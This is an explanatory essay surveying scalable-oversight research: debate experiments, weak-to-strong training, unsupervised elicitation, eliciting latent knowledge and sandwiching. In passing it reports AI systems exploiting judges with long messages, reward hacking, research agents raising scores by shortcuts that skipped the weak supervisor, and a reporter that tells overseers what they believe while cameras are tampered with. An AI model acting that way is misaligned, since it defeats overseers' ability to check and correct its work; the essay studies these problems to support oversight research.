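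Alice gets a small reward at the start if Bob thinks her answer is likely. After that, she earns points in proportion to Bob's errors, but only if she gets their direction right. In the middle rounds, an error means Bob's estimate for a claim doesn't fit his estimates for its parts. In the last round, it means his estimate doesn't fit the human's judgment.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will probably choose a range that has none, and his estimate will be off by ten percentage points. If she divides that range again, he will be off by about one point. She earns almost nothing, and Bob has beaten a false argument without finding its flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can always do this on average, using only moderately more computation than the prover.

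A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a true argument. Suppose Alice's argument has ten correct steps and needs all of them. Bob can insist that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 10% chance of being wrong. If he were right, her conclusion would be false, yet each of his estimates is off by only ten points, so she again has little to win.

The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

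*chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε*

for some fairly small number *ρ*. An argument with ten essential steps has a *ρ* of 10, and one with 100 has a *ρ* of 100. By contrast, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4 whether there are 12 studies or 1,200. To deny the conclusion, Bob must be at least 25 points off about some study, and Alice can choose that one.

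The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Honest estimators still beat false arguments, so this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because they depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and reserve this kind of debate for claims that rest on a large amount of uncertain evidence.

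The advice about the sea wall might be stable in this sense, if many separate considerations pointed the same way. But the theorem also requires an honest prover to know the answer to every subclaim, which a model that relies on a feel for the subject may not. Each extra subclaim multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by roughly eight, so Alice can use only a few at a time. And the protocol rewards honesty on average instead of guaranteeing the right verdict in each debate. With a *ρ* of 4 and four levels, developers might need something like 256 debates to get a useful training signal. (In July 2026, a revised version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem, which came from how the original had defined stability.)

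### When the judge can't see the text

Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate on systems more capable than people, but few existed in 2018. They suggested giving the debaters information that the judge couldn't see, so that greater knowledge would stand in for better thinking. This kind of gap is an *information asymmetry*. In a *skill asymmetry*, everyone sees the same material but the debaters are better at using it.

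"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The dishonest program could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change them. The judge sided with the honest program 88.9% of the time.

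Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate using stories from QuALITY. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it before a judge who had not read the story. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

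The comparison was *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. They had started close to 50% because they didn't know the story. The researchers estimated the highest achievable score at about 92.5%. On average, debate judges saw only 3.5% of the story.

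Debate helped the judge mainly because an opponent could bring up what a dishonest expert left out. Dishonest consultants, who argued without an opponent, fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge never got the key evidence out of the consultant. When judges got debates wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater had overlooked evidence or used it badly, which happened in 46% of those cases. Better debaters might fix that, but they would also be better at lying.

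When GPT-4 replaced people as debater and consultant, debate lost its advantage, and judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did and often repeated passages it had already used. It was also poor at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy easier to judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with language models in 2024. On the same reading test, their debates helped weaker judges, and judges reached more accurate verdicts when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

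The judges in these experiments could have answered the questions by reading the story. Debate gave them the few sentences they needed, and they could understand those sentences. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limited kind of expertise gap and that larger gaps in knowledge or reasoning skill might give different results.

### When there is nothing to quote

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of asymmetry. They took 128 questions, each with two possible answers, from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Most of those six involved mathematics, programming, logic or general knowledge, and one used images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and four language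 models of different strengths took turns as the judge. The table compares debate with letting the judge answer alone, without the article.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same as the debaters | Better | Worse |

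The two judges in the middle are the most relevant, since they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Debate clearly helped both when the article was hidden from them, but when nothing was hidden it helped only GPT-3.5, and the evidence for that was modest (*p* = 0.037). In the tasks with an article, every judge did best when it could read the article, which suggests that debate partly substituted for reading.

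Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues point out that a consultant that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. The results were more useful when the models chose their side. Judges usually accepted a lone consultant's choice, right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the choice, judges were much better at noticing a wrong one, though somewhat more likely to reject a right one.

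Human judges may get more out of debate than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people judged questions about scientific and technical developments that few of them would know well. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each had three turns of up to 100 words and no text hidden from the judge. For example, a judge might think that supersonic airliners never existed before reading a debate about American policy on them in the 1970s. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. They did not improve when they had a single consultant instead.

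The gain of 16 points is large, but 57.6% on a question with two answers is not much better than guessing. When the researchers asked about a related topic after the debate, the gain was about eight points and could easily have been due to chance. The accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. The judges lacked facts, so this is still a teachable gap, but they had no verified quotations and had to decide which debater to believe. People judging debates about controversial factual claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) did somewhat better, with 70.1% correct.

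Debate had mixed effects on model judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance.

### A judge who has to check the code

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to testing a gap in skill alone. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out the rule that changes one colored grid into another. The judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's proposed answer. A copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. In the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its answer without a critic.

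The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge recognizes correct answers and how well it recognizes incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The "solves" columns show the percentage of problems each model solved alone, and the last column shows how many points debate added to the judge's score.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
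| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but a critic made it much better at judging solutions. So debate can help a judge who lacks a skill as well as one who lacks a text. These gains look as large as those from debates about hidden stories, though the scores measure different things and aren't directly comparable. The first gain depended partly on the wording of the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points with simpler ones.

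Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

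A critic of a program can name an input on which it fails, and a critic of a puzzle solution can point to a square that breaks the rule. The judge can then work through that one case. Like the quotation in the reading experiments, it is small, specific and within the judge's ability to check. Perhaps it matters more whether a task has such evidence than whether anyone has hidden a text. The main judgments in the sea-wall advice have no such test case.

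Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. This fits poorly with the theory, in which long debates let a judge reach harder problems, but it may only mean that one objection was enough for these problems. The judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's accuracy. The critic had no incentive to mislead them, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have coped with a critic that tried to.

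Very weak judges may need a different format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. This method beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge, but it did worse than debate when the judge was either of two stronger models. A consensus may be easier to follow than a debate, but it offers less protection if both models make the same mistake.

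### Training debaters and widening the gap

These experiments mostly used models that had learned to be helpful and honest in ordinary training. Under the original proposal, models would train on the judge's verdicts, which would reward them for finding the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this on mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. Debate kept the judge's performance stable and reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns approval without doing the task better. But accuracy leveled off below what training on the correct answers could achieve.

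The researchers also had to restrict the critic. In early trials without limits, it soon dominated by writing at great length, because the judge favored long messages. They now expect training with debate to produce models that exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. Their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, and they warn that debates between superhuman systems might fail in quite different ways when people are the judges.

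*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates what happens to oversight as the capability gap grows. It models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher can expect to score about ten points in eleven games. It also covers *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next.

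At a gap of 400 points in general ability, nested oversight had an estimated 51.7% chance of success in debate, compared with 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a war game. In all four games, the chance of success fell further as the supervised system became stronger. The framework puts general ability on a single scale, so it can't be used to determine whether a judge who lacks knowledge would do better than one who lacks skill.

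## Training on weak supervision so that the overseer need not learn

Training on weak supervision requires less understanding from the overseer than debate, in which the judge has to understand at least the last claim. The overseer labels some examples as well as they can, mistakes included, and developers train the strong model on those labels, hoping it will become more accurate than the labels. This can work if the model already has the knowledge and the labels only have to indicate which part of it to use.

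### A small model trains a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small AI models in place of human overseers. Their title refers to a strong model outperforming the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from. For each task they trained three models:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels. This was the supervisor, and its answers on new examples were the weak labels.
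2. They trained a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score was the ceiling, meant to represent everything the large model could do at the task.

They then calculated how much of the distance between supervisor and ceiling the student had covered:

*performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)*

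A result of 0% means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which correctly identified 56.6% of a set of photographs. A much stronger network scored 74.9% after training on correct labels and 64.2% after training on AlexNet's. The performance gap recovered was therefore

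*(64.2 − 56.6) ÷ (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 ÷ 18.3 = 41.5%*

More than four in ten of AlexNet's answers were wrong, yet the student learned to do better than AlexNet.

The measure needs some care because it is a share of a gap. A smaller student network, whose ceiling was only 63.7%, scored 60.7% after training on weak supervision. It recovered about 58% of the gap, although it was less accurate than the other student.

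### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward models

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested the models on 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and on reward modeling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot.

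| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% with the largest students | Letting the student disagree with the labels |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the gap was small | Training a chain of models, each somewhat larger than the last |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the same conversations without labels |

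On the language tasks, the weakest supervisor and the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap with ordinary training and nearly 80% when the student could disagree. Ordinary training pushes the student's answer toward the weak label. The improved method pushed it toward a mixture:

*target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer*

Labels run from 0 for false to 1 for true, and the student's own answer is rounded to 0 or 1. The weight on that answer, α, rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and the student labels it false. The target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.175, so the student learns to keep labeling the claim false. This makes the student more confident in its existing answers, which is useful only if those answers are usually right when they differ from the supervisor's. With smaller students, the method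 did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The poor result for reward models matters most, because developers use them to shape how chatbots behave and because people's preferences are much less clearly defined than the best move in a chess puzzle. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work badly for superhuman models.

### Why a student can outdo its labels

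How well the student does depends heavily on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If 30% of the supervisor's labels are wrong at random, about 70% of the labels in any large group of similar examples are still right. The student's best guess is then always the right answer, and with enough data it could become almost perfect. But if the supervisor mislabels every long example, the student can learn that rule along with the task. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of errors, and the students' results varied widely.

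Students picked up some of their supervisors' errors. In reward modeling with a large gap between student and supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the labels. Larger students, however, copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a method that improves both the labels and the questions. It recovered up to 100% of the performance gap for some models on mathematics. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the student estimate whether it can already answer a question, and leaves out weak labels that might do harm.

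The supervisor may also contribute its own knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student that is right 60% of the time could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, and answers that the two know different things. In these experiments, the supervisor had learned the task from correct labels, so it had knowledge to pass on. On a task that no human can do, nobody would have correct labels to train a supervisor with, and the overseers would have only their own judgment.

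Still, the student can't bring out knowledge it doesn't have. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of copies of language models from two families, saved at different points in pretraining. Early copies failed to outperform their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on and was stronger in models that represented concepts as simple directions in their internal activity, like the directions Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero.

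Yao and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simplified model, in which the right concept is a direction in a space with a very large number of dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at a right angle to the right one, typically within about a degree in 10,000 dimensions. For a hard concept, it then learns next to nothing, even from correct labels. Pretraining gives it a better start. Close enough to the right direction, training on weak labels satisfies

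*pull toward the truth ≥ μ × r² − φ × r*

where *r* is the student's distance from the right direction, *μ* reflects how strongly correct labels would pull it there, and *φ* is a limit on how far the supervisor's errors can distort that pull. The right-hand side is positive only while *r* is greater than *φ ÷ μ*. The student therefore improves at first and then stalls at a distance that depends on the supervisor's bias. The proof guarantees this only for starting points within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the truth, though in simulations it worked from up to about 50 degrees away.

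In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that weak labels can lead a small two-layer student model to the right feature among those it formed in pretraining, without destroying its other abilities.

### Knowledge that people had already written down

Burns and colleagues point out a weakness in their own experiments that they call *pretraining leakage*. Before the student saw any weak labels, it had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which very probably included science questions much like those in the tests. When it answered better than its supervisor, it was using knowledge people had already written down, so the gap between them was wide but teachable.

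Such knowledge is easy to get out of a model because the model has seen people state it in answer to similar questions. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after training on correct labels. A superhuman system might learn by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did, or from measurements that nobody understands. What it learned would then be *latent knowledge*, information that a model has and uses internally but does not necessarily report. No one would have written it down, so the weak labels would have to connect it to a question for the first time. Burns and colleagues expect this to be harder, so their results may be too optimistic.

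The experiment with photographs avoids the leak. The student network had learned from unlabeled pictures, by a method called DINO, and its training included no category names. It still recovered 41.5% of the gap, so weak labels can bring out knowledge that nobody expressed in a model's training data. But people had devised the categories and could have sorted the photographs themselves. The researchers also left the network unchanged and trained only a final step that weighs its existing features, so the categories can't have been very hard to extract from those features.

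Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and did without the overseer's labels. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model, and scores each set by

*U = α × P − I*

*P* is high if the model can predict each label from all the others. For example, a model that has learned the concept of harmlessness can more easily predict the labels of "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests" from each other if both are labeled "true." *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both being labeled correct, and α sets how much weight *P* gets. The researchers then train the model on the labels that the search finds.

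After training on its own labels, the model checked solutions to school mathematics with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The model did better than five people hired to try another task, which was to choose which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. The people were right about 60% of the time, and the model was right about 80% of the time with either set of labels.

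This is closer to drawing out superhuman knowledge, and the researchers could score it only because the bloggers had stated their gender. But the people had no training in what to look for, so the gap may be teachable. Leakage from the training data isn't fully ruled out either. A language model is trained on a great deal of text that appears with the writer's name or pronouns, so it had examples to learn from even if nobody ever wrote down how men's and women's blogs differ.

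### Other things that fit the labels

Training on weak labels does not require the overseer to learn anything, so it could in principle work with any gap, including one that no human will ever close. But the model must represent the wanted concept in a form that weak labels can distinguish from everything else it has learned. Wen and colleagues showed how their method fails without this. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than chance, because the idea of a good poem has nothing to do with mentioning the sun.

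In a less artificial case, the model may have the right concept but settle on a more prominent one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions in the hope that the model will do well on hard ones. They gave a model pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a remark that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, a larger drop than extra punctuation caused.

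The same researchers also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly all the methods produced answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no correct answer, the methods were often about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, reports that one method labeled every liberal opinion as correct.

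Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, and did not test weak-to-strong training itself. Human labels might steer a model away from political leaning, since people can tell a liberal opinion from an accurate statement. But labels can't rule out a concept that matches them on every example. Canavan and colleagues warn that when there are no correct answers to compare with, a method that has found the wrong concept may give no sign of it until something goes badly wrong.

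### High scores that needed the answers

Researchers have now almost closed the gap on some tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models on a chat-preference task. The Claude agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on programming.

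These tasks still concerned things people know, though the researchers made sure that the student couldn't solve them just by remembering its training text. The agents also had help that no overseer of a superhuman system would have. They never saw the correct answers, but they could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that did have them and get back the share of the gap recovered. They worked out hundreds of hours' worth of ideas against that score. It played the part of the expert in the outer loop of a sandwiching experiment. (Burns and colleagues had checked against correct answers while developing their methods too, but kept about half of the language tasks and their largest model for the final tests.)

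The agents sometimes raised the score without using the weak supervisor at all. One told the student to choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem because it was usually right. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified these entries. When they tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training data, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance. They think a more careful attempt might do better, but the trial shows that a method that nearly closes the gap between one pair of models can do little for another.

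### What Alice says and what Alice thinks

For some questions, nobody could ever supply an answer to check the model's answer against. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagines a model that is very good at predicting what Alice will say next. Developers can train and check it by comparing its predictions with what she says. The model may predict her so well because it represents her thoughts in detail, but nobody can check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way.

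Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter defines information as *accessible* if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on other accessible information would also provide it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict what happens over a day might also predict what happens over a month. Anything else is *inaccessible*. Weak supervision relies on the second kind of access. Overseers label what they can and hope the model will also give honest, competent answers to questions they can't label.

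Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a model that accurately predicts where the planets will appear in the sky many days ahead. Anyone can check the predictions by looking up, but they can't learn from this why the planets move as they do or what else follows from it. Whatever the model has picked up about gravity is inaccessible until someone extracts it, though a schoolchild might then be able to understand it.

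Christiano did not think dividing tasks or holding debates would be enough by itself, because he expected models to eventually have knowledge that those procedures never produce. An overseer universal in his sense would have all of that knowledge, but nobody knows how to build one.

### Two reporters that agree on every label

In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, turned the problem into a precise puzzle in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They suppose that developers have trained a model to predict what cameras will show after any sequence of actions. A planner then picks actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions might tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen when it isn't. The predicting model may have information about the tampering, since it had to compute what the cameras would show,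 but the video doesn't reveal it.

The standard example is a vault meant to protect a diamond. Developers add a second part, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. To train it, people label situations simple enough for them to understand. The developers want a *direct translator*, which answers using the information in the predictor's internal state. They might instead get a *human simulator*, which predicts what the video will show and what a person watching it would conclude.

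| Situation | What a person would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters, and the diamond stays in view | There | There | There |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera | There | Gone | There |

People can label the first two rows correctly, and both reporters agree on them, as they would on any number of similar rows. A label records what a person believes, so both reporters match it when the belief is true, but only the human simulator matches it when the belief is false. Labels can therefore never favor the direct translator, and mistaken ones favor the human simulator. Better-informed people would supply better labels, but a reporter could learn to simulate those people too.

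Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about a chatbot. If its teachers never make a mistake, training rewards it equally for saying what is true and for saying what its questioner believes is true, so which one it learns is a matter of luck.

It will probably learn whichever is easier. According to ARC, the core difficulty is mapping the AI's model of the world onto a human's. If the predictor represents the vault in terms of doors, people and diamonds, the translation may be short. If it uses concepts unlike ours, the translation could be long and complicated, and predicting what a person would say could be simpler, especially for a language model, which has had a lot of training in that.

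Burns and colleagues were concerned that a large model might find small models' mistakes hard to copy, while a superhuman model would easily predict what humans think. So they made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question and asking what the student thought. Ordinary training then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, down from about 20%. The method that let the student disagree recovered about 5%, down from about 80%, though it still worked on several tasks. The students had the same knowledge as before, but they could now predict the labels by copying the supervisor's stated opinion.

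The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for ways to make training favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The human simulator needs only the video, so its answers should stay the same when the predictor's internal state changes in ways the video doesn't show. One proposal was therefore to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on that internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which a human simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers would then vary as required without being any more truthful.

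*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under human oversight of varying quality, telling it each time how good the oversight is, and, once it is deployed, asking it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This might bring out knowledge that no single evaluator had. But the ideal evaluator never appears in training, so the model has to work out from the real ones what such an evaluator would approve. It might conclude that the ideal evaluator knows whether the diamond is in the vault, or only that the ideal evaluator watches the video very carefully.

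## Whether the difference undermines the analogy

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published an essay called *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. One reader commented that people could align ever more capable AI systems by a kind of induction, in which each model helps them align a slightly more capable successor. As evidence that the induction step works, the reader cited Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment and wrote that "it worked wonderfully." Bowman and colleagues reported less than that, since their participants beat the model but fell short of experts. Still, the comment makes explicit the inference that sandwiching experiments invite:

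1. Using some method, novices got a model more capable than themselves to perform about as well as it would under expert supervision.
2. The experts took no part until they graded the result, so the method worked without them.
3. Whatever made it work will also be present when people oversee a system more capable than any human.
4. Therefore, the method will work on that system too.

The missing expert matters to the third step. Experts were kept out of the experiment, but participants could still get expert knowledge from the model, which had been trained on their textbooks. When a participant asked what a negative covenant was, the model gave an answer that lawyers had put into words long before. The method may have worked because experts had already written down the knowledge that participants lacked.

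The knowledge could have been convenient because it was easy to put into words, short, already present in human writing, or accompanied by checks that people had devised. If a method relied on none of these features, whether any human has the knowledge makes no difference to how the method works.

The most informative experiments are therefore those that lacked one of these conveniences. The four grandmasters improved at AlphaZero's concepts without a verbal description of them, though the study had no control group. Weak labels also worked to some extent on a network that had learned from unlabeled photographs, so the knowledge doesn't have to come from human writing. Lean could check the Riemann proof regardless of its length, but length did hinder the people who judged short quotations from film reviews.

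Overseeing AI is hardest without objective checks. In a 2026 project, Anthropic had AI agents search for fixes to alignment failures. It deliberately chose failures for which fixes could be tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by fallible humans. It contrasted these with problems such as scalable oversight, where flawed human judgment can let errors through.

Teachable gaps don't always have these conveniences. Chick sexing can be taught, but professionals couldn't state the rule they used. The science behind GPQA's questions is published, yet half an hour with a search engine barely helped outsiders answer them. The computer's discovery about two bishops against a knight was new to everyone, but it can be stated in one sentence. A sandwiching experiment can therefore be harder in some respects than overseeing a machine that has discovered something new.

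### What each method assumes

| Method | What it assumes about the gap | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with the model | The overseer can follow the missing knowledge once the model explains it, and can catch mistakes by comparing answers | Knowledge that no person can follow, or a mistake the model makes every time |
| Iterated amplification | The question divides into parts that a person can judge, alone or with helper models | A judgment that works only on the whole, as in recognizing a face |
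| Debate | Every false answer has a flaw that the opponent can find and trace to something the judge can assess | A flaw that neither debater can find, or evidence too scattered to point to |
| Proof checking | People can state the question exactly and understand the statement | A fuzzy task, or a theorem about concepts the system invented |
| Weak supervision | The model already has the right concept, and the labels single it out | Another concept that fits every label, such as what a person would believe |

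None of these methods needs a person who already has the model's knowledge. Chatting comes closest to needing one, because the overseer has to learn something, but the knowledge can be new to everyone as long as people can learn it. The other four could in principle work even if nobody ever learned it.

Most of the failures in the last column can also happen when the gap is teachable. For example, everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be in a vault, yet labels can't identify the honest reporter. But some failures become more likely as a system's knowledge becomes less like ours. If a recommendation depends on thousands of faint statistical patterns, a debater may have no small piece of evidence to show the judge.

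A lack of experts is more certain to undermine the experiments than the oversight methods themselves. Zhou and colleagues measure a method by how close non-experts come to the result that expert supervision would achieve. Researchers can't measure this without experts or an answer key, so a method might still work without anyone being able to show it.

### Why the methods might keep working

Cotra considered this problem in an appendix to her 2021 proposal. She imagined a model that had become better than all humans at a fuzzy task such as picking stocks, so that researchers had no reference model trained on reliable answers to compare it with. She thought methods developed through sandwiching had a good chance of continuing to work if researchers had kept the experts' knowledge out of the tools they gave the novices, and if similar tools had worked in several subjects and for people at several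 levels of ability. In that case, she saw no particular reason for the tools to fail when a model went from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable.

A simple case supports her. Suppose only one doctor understands a rare disease, and a hospital has a method that lets other doctors get good advice about it from a model. If the specialist dies, the method will work as well as before, because the model, the other doctors and the disease are the same. The hospital will have lost only its means of checking the advice. In this sense, the level of the best living human is an arbitrary point for a method to stop working.

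This argument covers only models slightly beyond the best humans. Cotra's conditions are demanding, and no method has yet met them. Bowman and colleagues tested only two kinds of question on a few people. In later experiments, whether debate helped depended on the judge and the task. Cotra later said she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, defends the analogy in another way in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). He argues that people think too much about actions that humans could never understand. He considers it more central that a system may take many actions, any one of which people could understand given enough time, but that they don't have time to study them all. He therefore sees the purpose of scalable oversight as getting better judgments per hour of human time.

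Suppose a company has 200,000 hours of reviewers' time and 100,000 actions to review, which allows two hours for each. Reviewers can't properly assess an action in two hours if it takes 300 to understand, although the company has enough time to investigate hundreds of such actions. Only an action that took more than 200,000 hours to understand would be impossible for the company to assess. A useful protocol would reduce the time needed to understand a 300-hour action to something closer to two hours.

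Shlegeris concedes that the distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, because checking them would exhaust any budget. But he expects much of the risk to come from early powerful models that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape notice if the company spent its whole budget on reviewing that action, but very plausible that it would escape a routine review.

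On Shlegeris's view, the timed readers in Bowman and colleagues' experiment are a good model of a hurried reviewer, even though their gap seemed the most artificial of all. Reviewers can also stand in for the missing expert by spending 300 hours on a few of the cases to grade their own two-hour judgments. He suggests measuring how much people's judgments improve as they get more resources, for example when they search code for hidden vulnerabilities. If large models learn well from few labels, developers could also train them on a small number of very careful ones.

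In the discussion of the essay, Shlegeris's view was challenged over what it means to understand an action. If an AI submitted a change to a program, for example, a reviewer would need to know the purpose of the change, some of the surrounding code and the tests the AI had added. The reviewer would need to know how good the solution was, but not what the best possible solution would be. That is a lower standard than having the AI's skill, and people could meet it even for some skills no human could acquire.

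Recent experience at AI companies suggests that lack of time has limited human oversight sooner than lack of understanding has. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon." He wrote that staff had no real choice but to have another copy of the model read its output, and that people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier.

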